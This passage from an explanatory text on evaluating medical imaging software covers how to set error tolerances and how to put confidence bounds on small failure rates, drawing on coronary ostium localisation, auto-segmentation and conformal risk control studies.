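The researchers set the anatomical limit by taking the average diameter of the opening in women's hearts from an earlier anatomical study, subtracting two standard deviations and halving the result. A point within this distance of the centre should be inside the opening in about 98% of women, and in a higher percentage of men because their openings are larger. The limit may not suit children.

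The inter-reader limit comes from comparing each reader's point with the average of the other two readers' points on the same scan. The left limit is larger because the left opening is wider and its edge is less distinct.

The three limits divide the results into four grades:

- *Optimal*: the error is no larger than the anatomical limit.
- *Good*: the error is above the anatomical limit but no larger than the inter-reader limit.
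- *Acceptable*: the error is above the inter-reader limit but no larger than 5 mm.
- *Failed*: the error is above 5 mm, or the software returned no point.

Each patient receives the worse of the grades for the left and right ostia. The researchers tested six models on 58 scans kept out of training, 50 from one hospital and four from each of two other datasets.

| Model | Median error, right ostium | Optimal | Good | Acceptable | Failed |
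|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinUNETR-V2 | 0.74 mm | 40 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| nnResUNet | 0.70 mm | 39 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| ResNet50 | 2.54 mm | 1 | 9 | 48 | 0 |
| ResNet101 | 2.63 mm | 0 | 9 | 48 | 1 |
| MedNeXt-S | 2.45 mm | 0 | 3 | 16 | 39 |
| MedNeXt-B | 6.30 mm | 0 | 1 | 12 | 45 |

The grades show differences that neither the failure count nor the median would show alone. SwinUNETR-V2, nnResUNet and ResNet50 all had no failures at 5 mm, but ResNet50 was much less precise. MedNeXt-S had a slightly lower median error on the right than ResNet50, yet it failed in 39 patients. Some of the MedNeXt models' errors were more than 180 mm, which means the models had marked a completely different part of the body.

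### Testing the three coronary limits

The anatomical limit has the clearest meaning, but it is smaller than the usual difference between human readers. The median human reading was 1.31 mm from the other readers' average on the right and 1.83 mm on the left, so most human readings would not be graded Optimal. SwinUNETR-V2 was graded Optimal for 78% of right ostia and 84% of left ones. The researchers rightly describe this as agreement with the reference, not proof that the model beats a human, because they trained it to reproduce the average of several readings.

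The inter-reader limit depends on the method of comparison. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the three readers' points, then

$$p_1-\frac{p_1+p_2+p_3}{3}=\frac{2}{3}\left(p_1-\frac{p_2+p_3}{2}\right)$$

Comparing each reader with the average of all three would have reduced the limits by a third, to 1.23 mm on the right and 1.73 mm on the left. The researchers avoided this because it partly compares readers with themselves. They compared each reader with the average of the other two instead, and estimate that this makes the limits about 6% too lenient, because an average of two readings is noisier than the three-reader reference used for the software.

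The choice of annotators affects the limit even more. For the left ostium, the distance that covers 75% of readings ranges from 1.80 mm for the most consistent annotator to 3.40 mm for the least consistent. The annotators were five master's students and one doctoral student in biomedical engineering, not heart specialists, so a different team could have produced a different limit.

The 75% figure is also a choice, and it would make a model as good as a typical reader look mediocre in the patient grades. By definition, a quarter of human readings fall outside the limit for each ostium. If errors on the left and right are independent, a typical reader would be outside at least one limit in $1-0.75^2=44\%$ of patients, and those patients would be graded Acceptable or worse.

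The 5 mm limit has the weakest basis. The researchers describe it as the point beyond which a result is no longer usable, for example as a starting point for tracing an artery, but they took the number from the most permissive earlier studies. Using it makes their failure rate comparable with some published ones, but doesn't show that tracing works at 4.9 mm and fails at 5.1 mm.

ResNet50's failure rate for the right ostium varies widely across the three limits from earlier studies. A quarter of its errors were below 1.75 mm, half were below 2.54 mm, three quarters were below 3.34 mm, and the largest was 4.75 mm.

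| Tolerance | Right ostia that fail |
|---|---|
| 5 mm | None |
| 3.5 mm | No more than about a quarter |
| 2 mm | Between half and three quarters |

The choice of tolerance hardly matters for another model, a version of SwinUNETR-V2 trained on fewer scans. Its errors were above 100 mm on three of the 58 left ostia and no larger than 2.59 mm on the other 55, so any tolerance from 2.59 to 100 mm would give the same failure rate of 5.2%.

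The right limit also depends on the use. A limit of 5 mm may be far too loose for placing a stent at the opening of an artery, which requires precision, but it could be too strict for tracing arteries. The researchers' own tracing program starts from the marked opening and connects it to an outline of the artery. In 26 of 1,998 cases, the outline stopped more than 3 mm short of the opening (14.6 mm in one case), but their review found the connections correct. This is only a hint that 5 mm is too strict for tracing, because a gap in the outline is not the same as a misplaced opening. A direct test would shift the starting point by 1 mm, 2 mm and so on, and record when the tracing begins to fail.

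The order of the grades may not carry over to other tasks either. Readers may differ by 2 mm when marking the centre of an 80 mm wide bladder. An anatomical limit based on the bladder's radius would be much larger than the inter-reader limit, and Good could no longer lie between Optimal and Acceptable. Anyone adapting the scheme should still use several limits with stated reasons, but work out their values and order again.

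### Absolute, relative and combined tolerances

An absolute tolerance is the same for every case, such as 2 mm. A relative tolerance is a share of the true size, such as 10%. A combined rule uses both. If $a$ is the absolute limit, $r$ is the relative limit and $s$ is the true size, the tolerance can be either the larger or the smaller of the two:

$$\tau_{\text{lenient}}=\max(a,\ rs)\qquad\qquad \tau_{\text{strict}}=\min(a,\ rs)$$

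| True size | Absolute (2 mm) | Relative (10%) | Larger of the two | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 2 mm | 0.5 mm | 2 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 20 mm | 2 mm | 2 mm | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| 100 mm | 2 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm | 2 mm |

The absolute limit allows a 40% error in the 5 mm structure. The relative limit allows only 0.5 mm of error there, which is less than the width of a voxel in many scans, but it allows 10 mm in the largest structure.

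KITTI and the ISO standard for glucose meters both use the larger of an absolute limit and a percentage limit, which allows for errors that do not shrink with the true size. The smaller limit is better when exceeding either one can cause harm. For example, an implant might leak if the gap around it is more than 2 mm, however wide the artery is, and it might not fit a narrow artery if the measured diameter is off by more than 10%.

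A relative limit needs a reliable size to divide the error by, and that size should come from the reference. Suppose the reference width of an artery is 20 mm and the software reports 22.1 mm. The error is 10.5% of the reference width, which fails a 10% limit, but 9.5% of the reported width, which passes. Dividing by the reported width loosens the limit whenever the software overestimates.

The same difficulty arises with faces. When a baby turns its head by 60°, the distance between its eyes in the image shrinks by about half, and the tolerance in pixels shrinks with it, although the height of the mouth and nose stays the same. The smaller tolerance may therefore account for part of the higher failure rate on turned heads.

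### Limits taken from the system's own results

A tolerance based on the system's own test results is circular. Suppose a team scores a system's outlines of 200 tumours and defines failure as a score below the 10th percentile of those scores. Unless scores are tied, about 20 outlines fail, however good the system is. If a new version improves every outline and the team recalculates the percentile, about 20 still fail. The limits of agreement in the aorta study have the same flaw.

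Such a percentile can still help people decide which cases to inspect. The tracing program in *Beyond Segmentation* flags a patient if a traced artery tree is shorter than 95% of the others, so it always flags some patients, even if every tracing is perfect. The paper defines failure by fixed limits instead, such as a tree shorter than 20 mm or a piece of artery at least 20 mm long that the program could not connect. Four of 1,000 patients had failures by these limits.

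A limit taken from an older system avoids that circularity. If a team fixes the limit at the old system's 10th percentile and the new system falls below it in 4% of the same cases, the new system is better by that measure. The result doesn't show whether 4% is safe, because nobody has checked whether falling below the limit is related to harm.

Choosing a familiar limit after the test can be just as misleading. A developer who saw that ResNet50's largest error on the right was 4.75 mm could pick 5 mm, cite earlier studies and report no failures. The report would be accurate, but the developer would have chosen the limit to fit the result.

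Using reader variability to set a tolerance can also be circular. If readers start from the software's proposals and correct them, the points they mark will be close to the software's answers and to one another. A tolerance based on these readings would be too strict for competing systems, and the reference would favour the system that made the proposals. Readers should therefore work independently when their differences will set the tolerance.

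### Fixing and reporting the tolerance

A developer without an official standard can set a tolerance in the following steps:

1. Name the decision that depends on the output, and estimate how large an error would change it. If there are several uses, set a separate limit for each.
2. Measure how much independent readers differ on similar images. If they differ by more than the proposed tolerance, improve the reference before the test.
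3. Choose an absolute, relative or combined limit, and decide whether errors in one direction need a stricter one.
4. Choose a stricter limit and a looser limit as well. The stricter one could come from reader variability or the size of the structure, and the looser one could mark an error that everyone would consider serious.
5. Record all three limits, with the reasons for them, before anyone sees the test results.
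6. Report the failure rate at the main tolerance first, followed by the rates at the other two. Count missing outputs as failures at all three.

If the consequence is unknown, the developer should say so and describe the limit as a convention or as a measure of agreement with readers. A convention is reasonable for comparing a new system with older ones, but it is a poor basis for telling a hospital that the system is safe.

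Reporting failure rates at extra limits shows how far the conclusion depends on the main one. Hutton, Cunningham and Hammond's three figures are much more informative than the 2 mm figure alone, because 26% of their landmarks were still more than 5 mm off. In the coronary study, nnResUNet had fewer failures than ResNet50 at 2 and 3.5 mm, and the two tied at 5 mm, so ResNet50 did not come out ahead at any limit. Whether it is good enough on its own, however, depends on the limit. For the right ostium, none of its errors exceeded 5 mm but at least half exceeded 2 mm, and nobody had yet tested which limit matters for tracing an artery.

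## Estimating a small failure rate from a finite test set

A model that sometimes fails can still have no failures in a finite test. In *Beyond Segmentation*, three models had no failures at 5 mm on 58 scans, but a model that fails on one patient in 50 would also have none on 58 scans about 31% of the time. Testers therefore need to report an *upper confidence bound*, the highest true failure rate compatible with the result.

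### When no case fails

If the true failure rate is $p$, each case passes with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ cases pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound at one-sided 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 58 scans, the bound is 5.0%. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 58 without a failure.

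The *rule of three* approximates $p_U$ as $3/n$, because $\ln(0.05) \approx -3$ and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ when $p$ is small.

| Cases, none of which fail | Upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 58 | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes at least 299 cases without a failure, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same mix of patients or roads on which the system will be used.

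### When some cases fail

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. If $k$ of $n$ cases fail, the upper bound is the true rate at which a test would produce $k$ or fewer failures only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The lower bound is the rate at which $k$ or more failures would occur 5% of the time. The Wilson method uses a normal approximation instead. With $\hat p = k/n$ and $z=1.645$, its bounds are

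$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The table gives both intervals for a test on 100 cases. Each upper end is a one-sided 95% bound.

| Failures in 100 cases | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.0% | 0% to 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.05% to 4.7% | 0.2% to 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% to 7.6% | 1.2% to 7.3% |
| 10 | 5.5% to 16.4% | 6.1% to 16.0% |

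The Clopper–Pearson bound holds with at least 95% confidence whatever the true failure rate is, so it is the safer choice for claiming that a system meets a limit. The Wilson interval is narrower, but it can exclude the true rate slightly more than 5% of the time. For example, a system with a true failure rate of 2.8% has a 5.8% chance of passing all 100 test cases, and the Wilson upper bound would then be below the true rate.

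A test that allows no failures also rejects many acceptable systems. If the permitted failure rate is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, the system has a 22% chance of passing 299 cases without a failure. Testers can improve its chances by using more cases and allowing a few failures.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
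| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

The tester has to choose a row before the test. Suppose a tester plans to use 299 cases but extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that figure.

### Bounds for a percentile

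A percentile error also needs an upper bound, which testers can read from the sorted errors without assuming a distribution. If the largest error in the test is below the true 95th percentile, then every case was among the better 95%. For $n$ independent cases, the probability of this is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n=59$. A test therefore needs at least 59 cases for its largest error to be an upper 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile error, and at least 299 for the 99th percentile.

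With 100 cases, the upper bound is the second-largest error, while the 95th percentile error is the sixth-largest. A system like C with only five bad cases in 100 has a 95th percentile error of 1 mm but an upper bound of 60 mm. With 1,000 cases, the upper bound is the 39th-largest error and the 95th percentile error is the 51st-largest, so the two are usually much closer.

### How large imaging tests are

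Most test sets in medical imaging research are too small to show a low failure rate. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from the 2023 conference of MICCAI, the main society for computer analysis of medical images. Among segmentation papers with a separate test set, the median test set had 62 images, and the middle half had between 25 and 223. Even if no case failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 11.3% for 25 images, 4.7% for 62 and 1.3% for 223. At least three quarters of these test sets were therefore too small to show a failure rate below 1%.

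Few papers state how uncertain their results are. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 segmentation papers from the same conference and found that 54.8% reported no measure of variability and only one gave confidence intervals. Yet 83.3% claimed to outperform earlier methods. A less systematic survey in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2023) found that more than 90% of papers on 3D segmentation in three journals lacked confidence intervals.

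For 77 of the conference papers, the 2024 survey reconstructed the missing confidence intervals from the average Dice score and the size of the test set. The median interval was 0.03 wide, while the median gap between the best and second-best methods was 0.01. The reconstruction relied on an estimated standard deviation, but the researchers checked it against results from 56 earlier competitions. These intervals are for average scores. An interval for a rare failure rate is usually much wider relative to the rate itself.

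### Testing the confidence intervals themselves

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of tests. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, checked how often common methods achieve this. They used 12 segmentation tasks and 12 classification tasks, in which software assigns an image to a category such as a type of skin lesion. With 19 models for each kind of task, they had 456 combinations of model and task.

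For each combination, the researchers

1. built a distribution that closely followed the model's real results, and treated it as the truth;
2. drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, usually 10,000 at each size, with sizes from 10 to 250 cases and up to 5,000 for some classification measures;
3. calculated a confidence interval from every artificial test set;
4. counted how many intervals contained the true value.

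A failure rate is one minus classification accuracy, so the same interval methods apply to both. In the accuracy results with 10 cases, the Wilson interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time in the median combination. The Clopper–Pearson interval contained it more often than the intended 95%, and the simple normal interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, performed poorly.

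The *bootstrap*, a popular alternative, draws new test sets at random from the original cases, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies. With 10 cases, intervals from two versions of the bootstrap contained the true accuracy only 88% and 91% of the time, but the shortfall became small above 25 cases. When failures are rare, the bootstrap can give a misleading interval even in much larger tests. If all 58 cases in a test pass, every resampled test also has 58 passes, so the interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 0%.

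André and colleagues also found that classification needs far more cases than segmentation. An interval 0.1 wide took about 250 cases for classification and 50 for segmentation, because each image in a classification test is scored only as right or wrong. Reducing a segmentation error to pass or fail likewise increases the number of cases needed. With 250 cases and a 2% failure rate, a 95% interval is only about 3.5 percentage points wide, but that is still wider than the rate itself.

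For segmentation, the study tested intervals for the mean, median, trimmed mean (which leaves out the most extreme cases), standard deviation and interquartile range. It did not test intervals for the share of cases beyond a tolerance, the 95th percentile across cases or the tail average. It used HD95 only as the error for each image.

BCa, a version of the bootstrap, failed badly for the median, and its coverage fell as the test set grew. The study attributes this to the median often staying the same when a single case is removed. The same is true of a 95th percentile, so the bounds from sorted errors are a better choice there. Intervals for the mean often failed when a few results were far from the rest, because a small test set can miss those cases entirely and produce an interval that is too narrow.

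### Comparing two systems

Comparing two small failure rates takes more cases than checking one against a generous limit. Suppose system X fails in 2% of cases and system Y in 4%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual two-sided 5% significance level. If each system has its own test set, the number of cases per system is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

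where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates and $\bar p$ is their average. This gives about 1,140 cases per system, or 2,280 in all.

Running both systems on the same cases at least halves the total number of test cases needed. The appropriate comparison is then *McNemar's test*, which ignores cases where both systems pass or both fail. If the systems have the same failure rate, each is equally likely to be the one that fails in any remaining case.

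Suppose that in 500 cases, model X fails on 10 and model Y on 20, with eight failures in common. X alone then fails on two cases and Y alone on 12. If each of these 14 failures were equally likely to be X's or Y's, a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time. Treating the results as if they came from separate test sets would give a probability of 6.4%, above the 5% significance level.

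The saving depends on how many failures the systems share.

| Share of cases in which both systems fail | Cases needed to tell 2% from 4% |
|---|---|
| 0.08% (failures are independent) | About 1,140 |
| 1% | About 780 |
| 1.5% | About 590 |
| 2% (Y fails whenever X does) | About 390 |

Two models with similar designs and training data often do poorly on the same images, which makes paired comparison more useful. Christodoulou and colleagues accounted for this overlap in their analysis of average scores. They estimated that showing a 0.01 improvement in Dice score takes a test set about ten times the median size of 62 images. They also estimated that 53% of segmentation papers had more than a 5% chance of being wrong about which of their two best methods was better.

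### When cases fail together

The formulas above treat cases as independent, but several structures on one scan or frames in one video often fail for the same reason. The *design effect* measures how much information this costs. If each patient contributes $m$ cases, then

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad \text{effective number of cases}=\frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same patient. It is 0 if cases fail independently and 1 if all of a patient's cases pass or fail together.

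The study of spine X-rays had 1,309 vertebrae in 144 images, or about nine per image. The table treats each image as a group.

| Correlation within an X-ray | Design effect | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,309 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 724 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 259 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 144 |

In that study, SAM-ViT-Huge with a box failed on about nine vertebrae. The upper bound on its failure rate is 1.2% if the failures are independent and about 2.3% if their correlation is 0.5. These figures are approximate because the number of vertebrae per image varied, which usually increases the design effect.

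A test with only nine failures gives a poor estimate of the correlation, so it is safer to define the patient as the case or to choose one structure at random from each patient. Neither is possible without patient identifiers. The public breast ultrasound dataset BUSI, for example, has 780 images from 600 patients but does not show which images come from the same patient. André and colleagues warn that ignoring such groups generally makes confidence intervals too narrow, though they did not study the problem themselves.

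### Estimating the tail from a fitted distribution

Some methods can estimate a very small failure rate from a modest number of cases, but each replaces missing data with an assumption.

One option is to fit a standard distribution to all the errors, but the estimated failure rate then depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Suppose 100 signed errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 mm. A normal distribution puts 0.09% of cases beyond 5 mm, while a Laplace distribution puts 0.9% there. Both predict less than one failure in 100 cases, so the test can hardly show which is right. Confirming the normal distribution's rate by counting would take more than 3,000 cases without a failure.

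Real segmentation results seldom follow a standard distribution. André and colleagues compared the results in their 12 segmentation tasks with 11 common distributions, including the normal, and found that none fitted adequately, except possibly the log-normal for two measures of average boundary distance.

*Extreme value theory* is less demanding because it models only the largest errors. The tester picks a threshold $u$ below the tolerance, such as 2 mm, and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which errors exceed it. The estimated failure rate at tolerance $\tau$ is

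$$P(E>\tau)\approx \frac{n_u}{n}\left(1+\xi\,\frac{\tau-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $n_u$ is the number of errors above $u$, $\sigma$ sets the scale of the excesses, and $\xi$ sets how slowly the tail thins out. When $\xi$ is zero, the bracketed term and its exponent become $e^{-(\tau-u)/\sigma}$.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 errors exceed 2 mm, the tolerance is 5 mm and $\sigma$ is 0.8 mm.

| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated failure rate at 5 mm |
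|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.005% |
| 0 | 0.12% |
| 0.2 | 0.30% |

With 50 large errors, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.14, so the data could easily be compatible with all three rows. The highest estimate is about 60 times the lowest. A tester who uses this method should report the whole range and show that the estimates do not depend heavily on the choice of $u$.

Both methods also assume that the largest errors continue the pattern of the smaller ones. A program that usually misses the opening of an artery by 1 mm but occasionally marks a different part of the body makes two separate kinds of error, and a curve fitted to the small misses can't predict how often the large ones happen.

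### Testing more of the hard cases

Testers can also include more difficult cases than the system would normally meet, then correct for this by weighting. The overall failure rate is

$$F=\sum_g w_g F_g$$

where $F_g$ is the failure rate in group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of real cases. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients have metal implants, and a test includes 200 patients with implants and 200 without. If 30 of the first group and two of the second fail, the raw failure rate is 8%, but the weighted rate is $0.05\times15\%+0.95\times1\%=1.7\%$.

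This approach is most useful when the hard cases account for most of the failures. It cannot make up for too few ordinary cases. If none of the 200 patients without implants fail, the upper bound on their failure rate is still 1.5%, so failures in this group could amount to 1.4% of all patients. The test therefore could not show an overall rate below 1%, however well the software did on patients with implants.

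Weighting also requires every kind of case to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) shows how far a result can move when selection favours difficult cases. Hüger tested a small pedestrian detector on sets of 200 street frames, each chosen in a different way from the same pool of 1,000. A scoring system ranked frames by signs of risk, such as small or partly hidden pedestrians, darkness, glare and crowds. A frame counted as a critical failure if it had at least one sign of risk and the detector missed at least one pedestrian.

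| Method of choosing 200 frames | Frames with a critical failure | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 34.0% | 95.5% |
| Simple rules written by a person | 35.0% | 94.7% |
| Highest risk scores | 98.5% | 87.3% |

The 98.5% shows that the scoring system was good at finding frames worth inspecting, which was its purpose. It does not estimate how often the detector fails on the road, and no weighting could make it do so, because the 634 frames with a risk score of zero had no chance of selection. The 34.0% is not a complete failure rate either, since it excludes missed pedestrians in those 634 frames.

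The share of pedestrians missed moved in the opposite direction. Hüger attributes this partly to the chosen frames, which had more pedestrians and more often included someone the detector found. Several of the risk signs came from the detector's output. If the detector found nobody in a frame, the system could not mark that frame as crowded or as having a small pedestrian, so frames with some of the detector's worst misses may have received low scores.

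The pool had gaps that no selection method could fill. Only two frames (0.2%) were flagged as night scenes. Hüger therefore recommends that the results be reported with a statement of which conditions the test barely covers.

### Guarantees on an average and guarantees on a tail

Some methods adjust a system so that its errors stay below a chosen level. *Conformal risk control* does this with a set of labelled cases called a calibration set. In *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, the loss for each image is the share of wrong pixels that the program fails to mark for a person to check, and the target is an average loss of at most 20%. If $L_j(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration image $j$ at setting $\lambda$, where a higher setting marks more pixels, the method chooses the lowest setting that satisfies

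$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}L_j(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le 0.20$$

The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the program misses every error in the next image. The guarantee applies to the average over many possible calibration sets and new images. It would allow the program to miss 20% of the errors in every image, or all of the errors in 20% of the images.

In experiments on images of skin lesions, a single setting for the whole image left 18.1% of errors unmarked on average, which met the 20% target. But for errors well away from the predicted outline, the average was 31.8%. Using separate settings for the regions near and far from the outline reduced this to 19.3%. Over repeated reshuffles of the calibration and test images, the rate for distant errors averaged 19.4% but exceeded 20% in 41% of the reshuffles. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the average across calibration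 sets and not to each set.

The paper also tested a tail guarantee that no more than 5% of images would have over 20% of their errors unmarked in a given region. For each calibration image, the researchers found the setting at which the image would break the 20% limit, then chose a final setting strict enough for all but about 5% of the images. This roughly doubled the area a person had to check, from 11.4% to 23.7% of a skin image and from 20.0% to 38.6% of an ultrasound image.

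Conformal risk control can also limit the tail failure rate directly, if the loss is 1 for a failed case and 0 for a passed one. The guarantee is still an average over calibration sets. For example, if all errors are different and come from the same population, the next error has a 1 in 59 chance (1.7%) of exceeding the largest of 58 earlier ones, averaged over all possible tests. For one particular test, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that no more than 5.0% of future errors will exceed the largest one.

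Neither kind of guarantee holds if the new cases come from a different population. When the settings from the first collection of skin images were applied to a second one, the share of distant errors left unmarked rose to 26.2%. Recalibrating with 100 images from the new collection brought the average back to 19.3%.

### Different patients, different failure rates

Failure rates can vary greatly between groups of patients. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) tested RatoGuide, a program that outlines organs for radiotherapy, on 69 patients. They deliberately included many atypical patients, such as people with a collapsed lung, a pacemaker or an artificial hip. Four reviewers scored every outline, and an outline failed if at least two judged that it needed complete redrawing or that the program had not recognized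 the organ.

| Organ | Typical patients | Atypical patients |
|---|---|---|
| Aorta | 10.0% (2 of 20) | 60.0% (9 of 15) |
| Oesophagus | 15.8% (3 of 19) | 40.0% (6 of 15) |
| Heart | 0% (0 of 20) | 26.7% (4 of 15) |
| Rectum | 0% (0 of 10) | 16.7% (4 of 24) |
| Seminal vesicles | 0% (0 of 10) | 37.5% (9 of 24) |

The average Dice score for chest organs fell only from 0.856 to 0.808 between the two groups, even though failures for the aorta rose sixfold. If the true failure rates for the aorta were equal, a difference at least this large would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000.

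The zero counts are much less informative. No failures in 10 typical patients is compatible with a true rate of 26%, and none in 20 with a rate of 14%. A developer needs at least 299 patients from a subgroup to support a claim that its failure rate is below 1%.

The overall failure rate for the aorta was 31.4%, but a hospital would have that rate only if 43% of its patients were atypical, as in the study. If 5% were atypical, the estimate would be $0.95\times10\%+0.05\times60\%=12.5\%$. Each hospital can use its own mix of patients in this calculation if its atypical patients resemble those in the test.

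The researchers also checked whether using the program's outlines would change judgements about radiation dose in the 34 patients treated in the pelvis. In one patient, the dose to the rectum exceeded a safety limit with the doctors' outline but appeared acceptable with the program's. With one such error in 34 patients, the true rate could be as high as 13%. More often, the program's outline made an acceptable dose look too high, which is less dangerous but could lead staff to change a good plan.

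### Looking for the cause of failures

The cause of a failure can show which groups a tester should count separately. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software*, examined the worst outlines of the liver, stomach and kidneys in 111 patients. Most of the stomach cases involved barium, a liquid that patients swallow to make the stomach visible on a scan. Two of the programs, Limbus and Radformation, produced 12 and 25 unusually poor stomach outlines, of which 10 and 21 respectively were incomplete in the presence of barium.

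A hospital that often uses barium should therefore expect more failures than one that rarely does. To estimate its own failure rate, a hospital also needs to know how often the software worked despite the barium. Testers who look only at failures cannot tell whether a condition causes them or is harmless but common.

Many of the apparent kidney failures came from the hospital's own outlines rather than from the software. These outlines sometimes left out the renal pelvis, the part of the kidney where urine collects, and they accounted for 19 of Radformation's 25 poor results and 18 of Siemens's 23. But 25 of MIM's 26 poor kidney outlines were broken into fragments on scans taken with a contrast agent injected into a vein.

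Fan and colleagues identified poor results from the spread of each product's own scores, so each product had a different cut-off and the study doesn't show which one fails least. For the liver, Radformation had 13 poor results and a largest HD95 of 118 mm, while Siemens had eight and a largest HD95 of 24 mm.

### A model results statement

The following statement is for a hypothetical program that measures the diameter of the aorta on CT scans.

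A measurement of the aorta fails if it differs from the average of two independent readers by more than 5 mm, or if the program returns no measurement. The manufacturer set this limit before the test because a larger error could change whether a doctor refers a patient for surgery. The permitted failure rate is 2%. Three hospitals supplied 1,214 consecutive scans, and a radiographer who had not seen the program's output excluded 14 because the aorta was not fully in view. This left 1,200 patients with one scan each, 400 from each hospital. The program failed in 12 of them (1.0%), and the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound (Clopper–Pearson) is 1.6%, which is below the permitted rate. The hospitals had five, four and three failures. The program failed in 5 of 100 patients with an earlier aortic repair (5.0%, upper bound 10.2%) and in 7 of 1,100 others (0.6%, upper bound 1.2%). Because the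 program may not meet the 2% limit after an aortic repair, staff should measure these patients by hand. Four of the 12 failures were missing measurements, six were errors between 5.2 and 8.9 mm, and two were errors of 27 and 31 mm that occurred because the program measured a neighbouring vein. The mean error was 1.4 mm in the 1,196 patients for whom the program returned a measurement.
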